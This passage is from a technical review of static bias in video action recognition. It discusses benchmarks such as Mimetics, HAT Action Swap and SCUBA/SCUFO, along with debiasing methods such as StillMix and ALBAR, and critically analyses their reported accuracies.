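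Training data also affects how much a network depends on frame order. In the R(2+1)D comparison by Sevilla-Lara and colleagues, shuffling frames hurt the network trained on temporal classes much more than the one trained on static classes. A network that tolerates shuffling may therefore have an architecture that can use frame order, but have been trained on clips that did not require it.

One way to control for unfamiliar input is to train a second network on clips with shuffled frames. *Are you Struggling?* (2024) does this with videos of people assembling things, where the task is to judge whether the person is struggling. Networks trained on ordered frames scored close to chance on shuffled test clips. Networks that had also been trained on shuffled frames did much better on these clips, though still worse than networks trained and tested on ordered frames.

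The near-chance accuracy therefore greatly overstates how much the task depends on frame order. But the retrained network may have learned static cues that the original did not use, so its accuracy does not show how the original classified the videos.

### What networks can learn about time

An action classifier may ignore the direction of time because its task does not require it, or because its design makes direction hard to register. Ghodrati, Gavves and Snoek (2018), in *Video Time*, trained networks on three tasks, each meant to measure one property of time in video:

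- Asymmetry: deciding whether a clip is running forwards or backwards.
- Continuity: picking the true last frame of a video from several candidates, after receiving only its beginning.
- Causality: recognising Something-Something actions, such as putting one thing into another, that consist of steps in a certain order.

They compared an LSTM, C3D and their own Time-Aligned DenseNet, in which each time step has its own layer that receives the results of all earlier steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

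| Task | Guessing | LSTM | C3D | Time-Aligned DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards or backwards, UCF101 | 50.0 | 67.5 | 57.1 | 79.4 |
| Choosing the last frame, 24 UCF101 classes | 25.0 | 46.9 | 51.9 | 56.3 |
| Something-Something actions | 0.5 | 15.7 | 28.2 | 30.4 |

C3D did only slightly better than chance at telling forward clips from reversed ones, even though it was trained for that task. The Time-Aligned DenseNet reached 79.4%, so the clips do contain signs of direction. If a C3D action classifier tolerates reversed UCF101 clips, part of the reason may be that C3D has trouble detecting those signs.

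The LSTM beat C3D on direction and lost to it on the other two tasks, so a single ranking of how well networks "model time" would be misleading. The Something-Something comparison is uneven, because C3D received 16 frames and the other networks received four. Static cues also help with that task, so its score does not measure causality alone.

### Keeping the motion and removing the appearance

All the tests so far leave the pictures recognisable. In *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, Ilic, Pock and Wildes (2022) made a version of UCF101 in which only the motion shows the action. They start with a frame of random coloured pixels, use software to estimate the optical flow between the first two frames of the real video, and shift the noise pixels by the same amounts. They repeat this for every pair of consecutive frames and fill any uncovered spots with noise from the first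 frame. A paused video looks like static on an old television, but when it plays, viewers can see, for example, someone doing push-ups.

Ilic and colleagues trained an image network, ResNet-50, on one frame at a time to check that single frames of the noise videos contain no information about the action. It reached 65.6% accuracy on the original videos and 1.1% on the noise videos, which is about chance for 101 classes. It reached 29.4% on images of the optical flow, which still show outlines, so a network that receives flow is not necessarily using movement.

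The comparison with people used five classes that an image network tends to confuse: swings, lunges, push-ups, pull-ups and jumping jacks. Ten participants first practised on labelled examples of each kind of video. They recognised 98.9% of the ordinary clips and 89.8% of the appearance-free ones. Most mistakes were on clips with fast camera movement.

The networks also trained on the appearance-free videos before the test. On all 101 classes, X3D-M, a compact 3D convolutional network, scored 81.5% on ordinary videos and 58.2% on appearance-free ones. SlowFast, which combines a slow and a fast stream of frames, fell from 82.9% to 55.4%, and the transformer MViT fell from 82.9% to 39.8%. SlowFast's fast stream alone lost only 4.6 points, but it scored only 50.5% on ordinary videos. Ilic and colleagues then built E2S-X3D, which receives optical flow as a separate input. It scored 73.9% on the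 101 appearance-free classes and 90.8% on the five-class version, where it did about as well as the participants.

These scores show how well each design can learn actions from motion alone, but not what a network trained on ordinary videos uses, because the researchers trained each network anew. Kumar and Giese (2026) tested the latter in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, using the same five classes. Their 22 participants and all their networks learned the actions from ordinary videos only.

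A second kind of appearance-free video consists of sparse moving dots. In the noise videos, the background stays still if the camera does, so the outline of the moving body can emerge over time and a viewer might recognise its shape. In the dot videos, each dot lasts at most eight frames before a new one appears elsewhere, and the resulting flicker makes the outline much harder to pick out.

The table puts the two studies together. Guessing gives 20%.

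| | Noise videos, after practice on them (Ilic and colleagues) | Noise videos, no practice (Kumar and Giese) | Dot videos, no practice (Kumar and Giese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.8% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| E2S-X3D | 90.8% | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| SlowFast | 70.2% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| I3D | 55.1% | 33.7% | 23.0% |

People needed little or no practice, but they had the advantage of having already watched the ordinary versions of the same clips, without being told the answers. SlowFast and I3D recognised more than 90% of the ordinary clips but did little better than guessing on the dot versions.

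Failing on noise videos doesn't show that these two networks ignore motion. SlowFast reached 70.2% on noise videos when it was trained on them, so the design can extract motion from noise. But a network trained on ordinary videos may detect a moving arm by its edge, and a frame of noise has no such edge. The network could rely on the arm's movement in every ordinary clip and still fail on noise videos.

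Another result from Kumar and Giese supports this caution. A network that received only optical flow scored 76.9% on ordinary videos and 67.6% on noise videos, without training on the latter. Noise videos have nearly the same optical flow as the originals, so the input was largely familiar to this network. Their full model, CG2-X3D, combines colour frames with optical flow and suppresses flow wherever neighbouring points move in different directions. It reached 68.4% on the noise videos and 64.3% on the dots. Without the suppression step, its accuracy on the dots was only 33.5%, even though the dots carried the same movement. Kumar and Giese had added that step specifically to handle flickering dots.

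## Test videos in which the scene and the action disagree

A network may fail on frozen clips or noise videos because they remove the cue it relied on, or because the input is unfamiliar. A conflict video, such as one of a violinist on a baseball field, can distinguish these explanations because it contains two cues that point to different labels. A wrong answer can then show which cue the network followed.

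In *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) report that their 3D convolutional network labelled 74.5% of ordinary Kinetics-400 clips correctly. It still labelled 38.7% correctly when they painted a grey box over every detected person, and 45.7% when they painted over everything outside the boxes. As with the blacked-out clips of He and colleagues, these results don't show whether the people or their surroundings determine the label when both are visible.

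When the scene and the action in a video disagree, the network can predict the person's action, the action that goes with the scene, or something else. Unfamiliar input may cause various errors, but there is no reason for them to concentrate on one particular label. A random guess among 400 classes would match the scene's label in one clip out of 400 on average. If a network predicts the scene's label for 30% of the clips, its predictions depend on the scene.

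### Mimed actions

Mimetics is a set of 713 YouTube clips of people miming actions from 50 Kinetics classes. Most of these classes involve an object, such as playing the violin or brushing teeth. Weinzaepfel and Rogez searched in several languages for words like "miming" and "invisible", then watched hours of video to find more clips. They made sure that a person could recognise each action. Researchers train networks on ordinary Kinetics clips and use the mimed ones only for testing.

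In some clips, the scene conflicts with the action. Footballers celebrate a goal by pretending to bowl with the ball, and a 3D network predicts "shooting goal (soccer)". Someone mimes playing the piano on a table covered with a cloth, and the network predicts "massage back". In other clips, the usual object and place are absent, as when a mime artist plays an invisible violin. These clips have no competing scene label whose predictions could be counted, so the benchmark measures only accuracy.

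The 3D network that scored 74.5% on Kinetics with colour video as its input scored 8.6% on Mimetics. The same design with optical flow as its input scored 11.8%. SIP-Net, a small network that receives features from a pose estimator, scored highest, at 14.2%. It scored only 32.8% on Kinetics, but it kept more than two fifths of that accuracy on the mimed clips, while the colour network kept less than an eighth. The comparison is rough because the Kinetics figures cover all 400 classes.

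Weinzaepfel and Rogez also marked by hand the 129 clips that still contain a relevant object or scene. The published percentages imply that the colour network labelled about 60 of all 713 clips correctly, but only about 26 of the 584 clips without a relevant object or scene. More than half of its correct answers therefore came from the 129 marked clips, which make up less than a fifth of the total.

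The 8.6% is still a poor estimate of how often the network ignores the person. Mime artists exaggerate, and SIP-Net scored only 5.4% on their clips, compared with 17.8% on everyone else's. Kinetics also has separate classes for eating different foods, which are hard to tell apart when there is no food. When Weinzaepfel and Rogez trained SIP-Net on just the 50 classes in Mimetics, its accuracy rose to 25.1%.

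Which network did better depended on the size of the missing object. For actions with large objects, the colour network scored 6.7% and SIP-Net 17.5%. For actions with small objects or none, the colour network scored 11.2% and SIP-Net 9.0%. Weinzaepfel and Rogez explain that a toothbrush or a baseball is barely visible in most training clips, so the network had to learn from the hands, face or body.

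### People pasted into another scene

Collecting mimed clips by hand is slow. Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation* (2022), produce conflict videos automatically with software they call the Human-centric Analysis Toolkit, or HAT. Its Action Swap videos take three steps:

1. A segmentation network marks the person's pixels in every frame of a clip from class A.
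2. An inpainting network erases the person from a clip of class B and fills the hole with plausible scenery.
3. The software pastes the person from the first clip onto the second.

Chung and colleagues used only the 5,631 of 19,877 Kinetics-400 validation clips in which the person covers between 5% and 50% of every frame, and they gave each clip three different backgrounds. They report human accuracy, which is the share of videos for which the model predicts class A, and background error, which is the share for which it predicts class B.

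When 74 published models were tested on videos of a person against a background from a randomly chosen other action class, they predicted the person's action in 16.8% of the videos on average and the background's action in 29.5%. Every model predicted the background's action more often than the person's.

Chung and colleagues also varied how well the background fits the action, using a network trained to recognise places. A close background comes from one of the five classes with the most similar scenes, and a far one from one of the 200 classes with the least similar scenes. The table shows results for a 101-layer SlowFast.

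| New background | Person's action | Background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Another clip of the same class | 69.6% | – |
| Close class | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| Random class | 18.2% | 33.6% |
| Far class | 15.4% | 40.0% |

The first row is a control for the pasting. Its videos also have cut-out edges and mismatched lighting, and accuracy is still 69.6%. But the background in these videos also shows class A, so a network could get the answer right without using the pasted person. SlowFast scored 56.1% on the validation clips after the software erased the person.

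A better check on the pasting is to show the person alone on a plain background. Chung and colleagues also did this, and the models scored only around 20%, about the same as SlowFast's 18.2% with random backgrounds. The cut-out person seems hard for these networks to recognise on any background. Much of the low human accuracy may therefore have little to do with the new background, and the scene is the best evidence left when the person is barely recognisable.

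One reason may be that HAT treats anything a person holds as part of the background. When the software cuts out someone drinking coffee, it leaves out the mug. Objects that the erased person was using can also remain in the scene, so background error measures the influence of objects as well as places. Clothing stays with the person, so a network that recognises a judo suit can score higher on human accuracy without using any movement.

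Chung and colleagues acknowledge that errors in segmentation and inpainting limit the quality of the videos, but they found that human accuracy correlates strongly with accuracy on Mimetics, which contains no pasted people. This is good evidence that HAT ranks models sensibly, but it doesn't show that its percentages would hold for real videos.

Both scores can rise together, because a model can also give one of the 398 other labels. One 152-layer network, ir-CSN, had a human accuracy of 19.5% and a background error of 30.8%. With pre-training on 65 million web videos, both scores were higher, at 25.3% and 32.1%.

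### Image-text and video-language models on the same clips

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) compares three types of model on Action Swap and Mimetics. Slow-Only is an ordinary action classifier. CLIP and SigLIP2 score how well an image matches a text, so they can classify an image by comparing it with the name of each action. InternVL3 is a video-language model.

InternVL3 was asked what action was being performed and given five options: the person's action, the background's action and three random others. For comparison, the other models were tested with the same five options and with the full list of 400. The table's second-to-last column, calculated from the two before it, shows how often the models named the person's action, as a share of the answers that named either the person's action or the background's.

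| Model | Options | Person's action | Background's action | Person's share of the two | Mimetics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 400 | 11.7% | 26.2% | 31% | 6.3% |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.3% | 15.1% | 22% | 5.8% |
| SigLIP2 | 400 | 4.1% | 20.0% | 17% | 4.6% |
| Slow-Only | 5 | 35.8% | 55.4% | 39% | 57.6% |
| CLIP | 5 | 29.3% | 53.7% | 35% | 46.8% |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 25.5% | 58.9% | 30% | 49.0% |
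| InternVL3-8B | 5 | 40.3% | 48.8% | 45% | 62.8% |
| InternVL3-78B | 5 | 45.7% | 48.4% | 49% | 66.6% |

Changing the number of options raised Slow-Only's accuracy on the person's action from 11.7% to 35.8%, with no change to the network. The three random actions in the five-choice test are easy to rule out, and InternVL3-78B picked one of them in only about 6% of the items. The test is therefore close to a choice between the person's action and the one the background suggests, and the largest model split its answers almost evenly between those two.

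InternVL3 did better than the other models under the same five options, but the model types differ in more than their training. CLIP and SigLIP2 received only the middle frame of each video, so they could not use movement. On backgrounds from "presenting weather forecast", CLIP named the background's action 89.1% of the time and the person's 3.6%. Background errors were also very high for "cutting pineapple" and "cleaning toilet", which fits the point about objects that stay in the scene. For "dancing ballet", which has no distinctive setting, the background error was zero.

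Zhou and colleagues then varied the size of InternVL3 and the number of frames separately. Larger models named the person's action more often than smaller ones, but named the background's action about as often. More frames improved both scores. Zhou and colleagues conclude that temporal information helps the model focus on human motion. But part of the gain may come from seeing more poses, as with longer inputs on Diving48. Testing the model on shuffled frames would help to check this.

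The wording of the question also affects the answers. With the neutral question, GPT-4o mini named the person's action in 39.1% of items and the background's in 51.4%. Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, write 20 alternative prompts and revise them based on the scores. With the best prompt, GPT-4o mini named the person's action in 46.7% of items and the background's in 41.6%.

All 20 prompts ask for the person's action regardless of the surroundings, but human accuracy ranged from 39% to 47% across them. That spread is wider than the gap between the 8-billion- and 78-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3, so a score from one prompt is an unreliable basis for comparing models. Even when told to look only at the background, GPT-4o mini named the background's action in 53.0% of items, hardly more than with the neutral question.

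InternVL3 and GPT-4o mini are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so these percentages describe an older generation of models. The MASH-VLM paper (2025) studies "action-scene hallucination", in which a video-language model gets the action wrong because of the scene, but according to Zhou and colleagues, it does not measure how much models rely on the person compared with the background.

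### Keeping the actor and replacing the background

Action Swap cannot separate a person's movement from their clothes or pose. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces two linked test sets to do so.

The first, SCUBA, tests for static cues in the background. It keeps the moving actor and replaces everything else with a still image. Each new frame is

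x̂_t = m_t ⊙ x_t + (1 − m_t) ⊙ z

Here x_t is the original frame at time t, z is the new background, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask m_t is 1 on the actor and 0 elsewhere, so a pixel on a runner's arm keeps its colour, while a pixel on the running track takes its colour from z.

The backgrounds in SCUBA are photographs of places, computer-generated pictures in various artistic styles, or wavy coloured stripes. A photograph can create a conflict by suggesting a different action. Stripes suggest no action, so using them makes SCUBA closer to an ablation.

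The formula uses the same z in every frame, so if the original camera followed a runner, the runner in the SCUBA clip runs on the spot in the middle of a motionless picture.

The second set, SCUFO, tests whether a model relies on static cues in the foreground. Li, Liu and colleagues pick one random frame from each SCUBA clip and repeat it for the length of the clip. The actor's clothing and pose remain, along with any object inside the mask, but nothing moves. They count a correct answer on SCUFO as a sign of foreground bias.

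Contrasted accuracy combines the two sets. It is the share of pairs for which the model is right on the SCUBA clip and wrong on the SCUFO clip made from it. Suppose a model takes the test on 200 pairs, with these invented results:

| | Right on SCUFO | Wrong on SCUFO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on SCUBA | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong on SCUBA | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The SCUBA accuracy is 90/200 = 45%, the SCUFO accuracy is 40/200 = 20%, and the contrasted accuracy is 60/200 = 30%. Subtracting the SCUFO accuracy from the SCUBA accuracy would give 25%, because it would also subtract the ten pairs that the model got right only when nothing moved.

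Contrasted accuracy has a serious weakness. Most people can recognise a pull-up from a still frame, so they would be right on both clips and score zero for the pair. A model that understands both poses and movement can therefore score low. A model can also raise its score by learning to answer wrongly whenever a clip is motionless.

### How ordinary networks score

Li, Liu and colleagues tested TSM, SlowFast and the small video transformer Swin-T without debiasing. The table gives their accuracies in percent. The SCUBA and SCUFO figures are averages over the three kinds of background.

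| Dataset | Network | Ordinary clips | SCUBA | SCUFO | Contrasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | TSM | 71.1 | 37.4 | 17.2 | 22.8 |
| Kinetics-400 | SlowFast | 65.6 | 35.8 | 20.8 | 19.0 |
| Kinetics-400 | Swin-T | 74.0 | 41.7 | 18.2 | 25.9 |
| HMDB51 | TSM | 70.4 | 38.0 | 19.2 | 22.0 |
| HMDB51 | SlowFast | 76.3 | 43.5 | 21.7 | 28.4 |
| HMDB51 | Swin-T | 73.9 | 43.9 | 20.5 | 27.8 |
| UCF101 | TSM | 94.6 | 25.6 | 4.2 | 21.8 |
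| UCF101 | SlowFast | 96.0 | 31.8 | 1.7 | 30.3 |
| UCF101 | Swin-T | 96.2 | 42.3 | 5.8 | 36.8 |

Replacing the background lowered the networks' accuracy by 30 to 34 points on Kinetics-400 and HMDB51. On UCF101 accuracy fell by 54 to 69 points, and a flaw in the UCF101 version makes even these drops underestimates. However, the ordinary and SCUBA columns do not cover the same clips, because masks were available for only 256 HMDB51 test clips from 21 classes and 910 UCF101 test clips from 24 classes.

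To check that the actions were still visible, Li, Liu and colleagues showed SCUBA clips to crowd workers and asked whether the moving parts showed a named action. Three workers judged each clip, and a majority confirmed the correct action in 876 of 910 UCF101 clips (about 96%), 222 of 256 HMDB51 clips (about 87%) and 8,681 of 10,190 Kinetics clips (about 85%). Half the questions named a wrong action, and the researchers excluded workers who accepted too many of those.

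The workers had a much easier task than the networks. They only had to judge whether a clip showed a given action, such as golf, while the networks had to pick the action from a list of 101. The wrong actions shown to the workers were random, so most were probably easy to reject. The check shows that the composites preserve the action well enough for people to confirm it, but it doesn't provide a human score comparable to the networks' 26% to 44%.

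Larger models did much better on SCUBA but only slightly better in contrasted accuracy. UniFormerV2, a large transformer initialized with CLIP's weights, scored 87.8% on ordinary Kinetics clips and 68.5% on SCUBA, 27 points more than Swin-T. But it also scored 44.0% on SCUFO, so its contrasted accuracy was only 27.0%, compared with 25.9% for Swin-T. Li, Liu and colleagues attribute this to strong static bias inherited from CLIP, which was trained only on images. UniFormerV2 would also get these scores if it were better at recognizing an action from a pose.

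### Adding a second, motionless person

Li, Liu and colleagues also made videos in which two people suggest different actions. They took a SCUBA clip with a striped background, cut a person out of one frame of a video from another class, and pasted that person into every frame of the clip, beside the moving actor. The correct label is still the moving actor's action. One clip shows a golfer swinging next to a motionless tennis player.

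Accuracy after the insertion should be compared with accuracy on the same striped clips before it. The table gives both for Swin-T. The last column gives results for a simpler test, in which the network has to choose between the moving person's action and the still person's.

| Dataset | Stripes only | Second person added | Moving person's action, two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 44.8% | 25.3% | 72.8% |
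| UCF101 | 54.9% | 44.7% | 81.9% |
| HMDB51 | 41.4% | 36.6% | 85.0% |

Swin-T lost 19 points on Kinetics, 10 on UCF101 and 5 on HMDB51. Li, Liu and colleagues take the loss on HMDB51 as clear evidence of foreground static bias. The last column supports the more limited conclusion that static appearance sometimes determines the model's choice. When the only options were the two people's actions, Swin-T chose the still person's action in 15% to 27% of the clips and the moving person's action in the rest.

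Some of the lost accuracy may have other causes. A second figure adds clutter, and the final resizing of the picture may make the moving actor smaller. The score with the full list of classes counts only correct answers, so it does not separate errors that name the still person's action from other errors. HAT's background error makes that distinction for scenes. The effect also depends on the network. TSM scored 27.4% on the striped UCF101 clips before the insertion and 27.7% after it.

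### Background left in the UCF101 clips

The quality of a SCUBA clip depends on its mask. Li, Liu and colleagues used hand-drawn outlines of people for HMDB51 and segmentation software for Kinetics. For UCF101 they had only rectangles around the people, so m_t is 1 across the whole rectangle and the clip keeps everything inside it, including part of the original scene.

*ALBAR* (Fioresi, Dave and Shah, 2025) shows an example of this in a skiing clip. Stripes have replaced the background, but a rectangle of snow still surrounds the skier. A network that recognises skiing by the snow can still classify the clip correctly, even though the test is meant to expose this shortcut. Li, Liu and colleagues had noted in their supplement that the UCF101 clips contain useful background information, but they kept the scores.

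Fioresi and colleagues replaced the rectangles with outlines from a video segmentation model and checked every clip by hand. The table shows the effect on three versions of Swin-T. StillMix (Li, Liu and colleagues) and ALBAR (Fioresi and colleagues) are training methods meant to reduce static bias.

| Training | SCUBA, rectangles | SCUBA, outlines | Contrasted, rectangles | Contrasted, outlines |
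|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.3% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 17.5% |
| StillMix | 58.2% | 24.7% | 54.9% | 24.4% |
| ALBAR | 48.0% | 26.3% | 47.9% | 26.2% |

Contrasted accuracy fell by about half for all three networks. StillMix led ALBAR by seven points on the old clips, but ALBAR leads by about two on the new ones. The networks may not be identical across the two versions, since the ordinary one scores 96.2% on normal UCF101 clips in the first set of results and 95.5% in the second, but that difference is far too small to explain the fall.

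Leaked scenery is probably not the whole explanation either. The new clips may also be harder because they have lost objects that belong to the action. A rectangle around a person can contain a bicycle, a horse or a golf club, which a tight outline of the person may cut away. The crowd workers' 96% applies to the old clips, so it doesn't show how recognisable the new ones are.

The inserted-person scores also fit poorly with the repair. In the new results, ordinary Swin-T scores 49.4% on that test, up from 44.7%, even though its SCUBA accuracy has dropped to 18.8%. Adding a distracting second person should not make the task so much easier. Fioresi and colleagues describe rebuilding SCUBA and SCUFO with the new outlines but do not mention the inserted-person clips, so those may still contain the rectangles.

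Li, Liu and colleagues had run a check that might have caught the leak. They trained a simple classifier on scene features from ordinary clips and tested it on the composites, expecting it to fail if the old background was gone. On SCUFO, its accuracy fell by a factor of 6 to 12 for HMDB51 and Kinetics-400, and by a factor of 21 to 55 for UCF101. By this measure, the UCF101 clips seemed to retain the least of their original background. But the features describe the whole frame, and the new background fills most of it, so the classifier could easily miss a patch of snow that an action network had learned to use.

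## Training models not to use the shortcut

Debiasing means changing the training data, the loss or the architecture so that a model relies less on a shortcut. If a debiased model does better on clips with a replaced background, it must be relying more on something other than the background. That may be the person's movement, but it may also be a uniform, a pose or a tennis racket. The published methods differ mainly in which of these cues they leave available.

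### Features that do not reveal the scene

Choi and colleagues kept the training videos and changed the loss. Their network has a feature extractor, which turns a clip into a list of numbers, and two classifiers that take these numbers as input. One predicts the action and the other predicts the type of place. Kinetics has no labels for places, so an image network trained on Places365 supplies a probability p_m for each of 365 types of place. If the scene classifier gives place m the probability s_m, its loss for one clip is

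L_adv = −Σ_m p_m log s_m

The scene classifier is trained to lower this loss, L_adv. The feature extractor is trained to lower L_CE − λL_adv, where L_CE is the cross-entropy loss for the action and λ is 0.5, so its loss falls when the scene classifier does worse. For the singer on the baseball field, the extractor should keep the features that identify singing and drop those that identify the field.

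The second term, the human-mask confusion loss, applies to clips without a visible person. A detector finds the people, and software fills the boxes around them with the frame's average colour. Training then raises the entropy of the predicted action probabilities q_k,

H = −Σ_k q_k log q_k

which is highest when the network gives every action the same probability. A pool without a visible swimmer should no longer produce a confident answer of "swimming". But a network could also achieve this by detecting the flat boxes, and go on using the pool as a cue in ordinary clips.

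A scene classifier matched the image network's place labels for 29.7% of the clips after ordinary training and 2.9% after debiasing, which is still about ten times the rate of guessing. A different classifier might recover more scene information.

Choi and colleagues trained an 18-layer 3D network this way on 200 Kinetics classes. They then removed the classifiers and continued training on other datasets without the two extra losses. The table gives top-1 accuracy beside each dataset's scene bias.

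| Dataset | Scene bias | Ordinary pre-training | Debiased pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 2.92 | 53.6% | 56.7% |
| UCF101 | 4.09 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Diving48 | 1.26 | 18.0% | 20.5% |

On HMDB51, the adversarial loss alone gave 56.2% and the confusion loss alone 55.1%.

Choi and colleagues report that the relative improvement from debiasing shrinks as scene bias grows, with a correlation of −0.896. This would be expected if debiasing shifts the network towards the action, since a network that ignores scenes has less to gain on a dataset that can be solved from scenes. But the correlation is based on seven points, six of which are splits of HMDB51 and UCF101. Diving48's very low starting accuracy also inflates its relative improvement, and HMDB51 gained more in percentage points.

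They also applied the same pre-training to a network that locates and labels actions in single frames, and its detection score on a subset of HMDB51 rose from 32.5 to 34.5. This network receives one frame at a time and cannot use movement, so the improvement must come from static cues other than the scene, perhaps the person's pose or the objects nearby.

### Pasting people into other videos

Editing the training videos can also reduce scene bias. *Learning Representational Invariances for Data-Efficient Action Recognition* (Zou, Choi and colleagues, 2021) describes ActorCutMix, which cuts the people out of one training clip and pastes them into another. The network then has to recognise fencing, for example, in a forest as well as in a gym.

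Their main aim was to learn from fewer labelled videos, and ignoring the scene was only one of several behaviours they wanted networks to learn. They trained networks to ignore the scene and the direction of time together, so that a clip gets the same answer forwards and backwards. By their count, 57 of the 101 UCF101 classes and 28 of the 51 HMDB51 classes do not depend on direction. They warn that this training would do harm where direction matters, as in moving an object from left to right.

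Cutting and pasting also leaves traces. *S3Aug* (2023) points out that the pasted people do not fit their new surroundings in space or time. A network might learn to find the actor by these mismatches, which ordinary videos do not contain.

FAME, from *Motion-aware Contrastive Video Representation Learning via Foreground-background Merging* (2021), selects moving regions and places them on backgrounds from other videos. It was designed for contrastive learning, in which a network learns, without action labels, to produce similar features for altered versions of the same clip. When the versions have different backgrounds, they still share the moving foreground.

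The FAME paper uses heat maps as evidence that its method makes the network attend to motion. In these maps, the trained network responds to two baseball players and not to the field around them. But the highlighted region contains the players' uniforms as well as their movements, so the maps can't show which of these the network is using. Fioresi and colleagues also illustrate the limits of such maps. Their ordinary and debiased networks both respond to the person in a clip of a baseball throw, but only the debiased one labels the clip correctly.

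### Mixing still frames into the video

StillMix, the method of Li, Liu and colleagues, does not need to separate a person from the background. It has three steps.

1. A reference network learns to predict the action from single frames chosen at random. Since it never receives more than one frame, it can learn only static cues.
2. The reference network then rates the training frames. For frame z, let p(z) be the highest probability it gives to any action. Frames with p(z) above a chosen percentile form the bank of biased frames. A picture of a golf course that yields "golf" with high confidence would qualify.
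3. During training, the main network receives some clips with a frame from the bank laid over them:

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ) Tile(z, T), ỹ = y

Here x is the original clip, Tile(z, T) repeats the still frame z for all T frames, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The label y does not change. For example, if λ is 0.6, x shows someone juggling and z shows a golf course, then 60% of each pixel's value comes from the juggling clip and 40% from the golf course, and the correct answer is still "juggling". Over many such mixtures, a golf course in the background no longer predicts the label "golf".

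Selecting biased frames mattered less than mixing in still frames at all. With TSM on HMDB51, contrasted accuracy was 33.1% with frames on which the reference network was confident, 31.2% with random frames and 29.2% with frames on which it was least confident. On UCF101, confident and random selection gave almost equal accuracy, at 24.6% and 24.5%. Li, Liu and colleagues explain that many UCF101 frames contain static cues to the action, so randomly chosen frames often contain them too.

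A network trained with StillMix can still classify videos without recognising movements. Because the added picture never moves, the network can learn to ignore whatever is motionless and identify the moving part by its appearance. Such a network would classify a person running in a judo suit as doing judo.

Some results suggest a wider benefit. On Something-Something v2, where static cues help less, StillMix raised TSM's accuracy from 57.5% to 58.7%. Features learned on Kinetics-400 with StillMix also transferred better to HMDB51, where a linear classifier trained on them reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for features from ordinary training.

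### Penalising answers on motionless clips

ALBAR, by Fioresi and colleagues, uses the network's own answers on frozen clips. For every training clip, it repeats one frame to make a motionless copy and passes both through the same network. The total loss is

L = L_CE + w₁L_adv + w₂L_ent + w₃L_gp

L_CE is the ordinary loss on the moving clip. The other three terms concern the motionless copy:

- L_adv is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, so training makes the correct label less probable.
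- L_ent is the negative entropy of the predictions, Σ_c p̄_c log p̄_c, so training moves the probabilities p̄_c towards equality.
- L_gp is the size of the gradient of the network's output with respect to the motionless input. It makes the output less sensitive to small changes in the still picture and keeps training stable.

A debiasing loss can lower accuracy on still clips without stopping the network from learning static cues. Fioresi and colleagues also trained the network with L_adv as the only addition, and its accuracy on SCUFO, the motionless test clips, fell from 20.5% to exactly zero. According to them, the network still learned the static cues but then confidently chose a wrong label.

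Contrasted accuracy, which is meant to measure reliance on motion, rose from 27.8% to 42.3% because it gives credit for wrong answers on still clips. Accuracy on the moving SCUBA clips fell from 43.9% to 42.3%, so the network became slightly worse at recognising moving people.

The entropy term is meant to prevent this, since a uniform prediction cannot be confidently wrong. With all three terms, SCUBA accuracy on HMDB51 reached 53.5%, so the full method improves recognition of moving people.

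It may not have removed the avoidance entirely. On the rebuilt UCF101 test, the full method scores 0.14% on motionless clips, while random guessing among 101 classes would score about 1%. The score could be below chance because the network still recognises some of these clips and avoids the right label, or because it gives nearly all of them the same few labels.

### The methods on the same tests

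HMDB51 allows the fairest comparison because its test clips lack the leftover scenery of the original UCF101 version. The table gives percentage accuracies for Swin-T, a transformer pre-trained on Kinetics-400. Fioresi and colleagues list their own results beside those of Li, Liu and colleagues for the other methods. The ALBAR figures are for a version that picks its still frames at random.

| Training | Ordinary clips | SCUBA | SCUFO | Contrasted | Stripes only | Stripes and a motionless person |
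|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 43.9 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 41.4 | 36.6 |
| Scene and mask losses (Choi) | 74.7 | 40.0 | 20.2 | 22.9 | 37.3 | 34.9 |
| ActorCutMix | 74.1 | 46.8 | 22.1 | 28.1 | 43.7 | 37.0 |
| FAME | 73.8 | 51.4 | 26.9 | 29.7 | 45.8 | 39.6 |
| StillMix | 74.8 | 51.8 | 13.4 | 40.3 | 49.7 | 47.4 |
| ALBAR | 73.2 | 53.2 | 0.4 | 53.0 | 50.1 | 49.8 |

The methods are all within two points of each other on ordinary accuracy, but on SCUBA, where the background is new, FAME scores 7.5 points higher than ordinary training.

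The last two columns show the limit of that gain. When Li, Liu and colleagues added a motionless person from another action to the striped clips, the ordinary network lost 4.8 points and the FAME network lost 6.2, a difference within the variation between training runs. FAME had made the network less dependent on the background, but a misleading actor harmed it as much as before. ActorCutMix lost 6.8 points. FAME and ActorCutMix both keep the original person in every training clip, so clothing and pose still predict the action as reliably as before. StillMix lost only 2.4 points and ALBAR 0.3.

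Li, Liu and colleagues also conclude that FAME and ActorCutMix increase reliance on static foreground cues, because accuracy on SCUFO rises. But accuracy could rise without any increase in that reliance, because SCUFO clips also have replaced backgrounds. A network that is less affected by unfamiliar backgrounds will recognise more of the still figures in front of them.

StillMix and ALBAR have an advantage in these tests because both train the network on motionless material that has no bearing on the correct label, and the tests contain similar material. It is less clear how much the methods change the way a network handles ordinary moving videos.

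In Fioresi and colleagues' Kinetics-400 experiments, ALBAR raised contrasted accuracy by 19 points, from 25.8% to 44.7%, but SCUBA accuracy by less than two, from 43.0% to 44.8%. Nearly all of the gain in contrasted accuracy came from the model no longer naming the action in still clips. A network could satisfy ALBAR's losses by checking whether anything moves and, if it does, relying on the scene as before.

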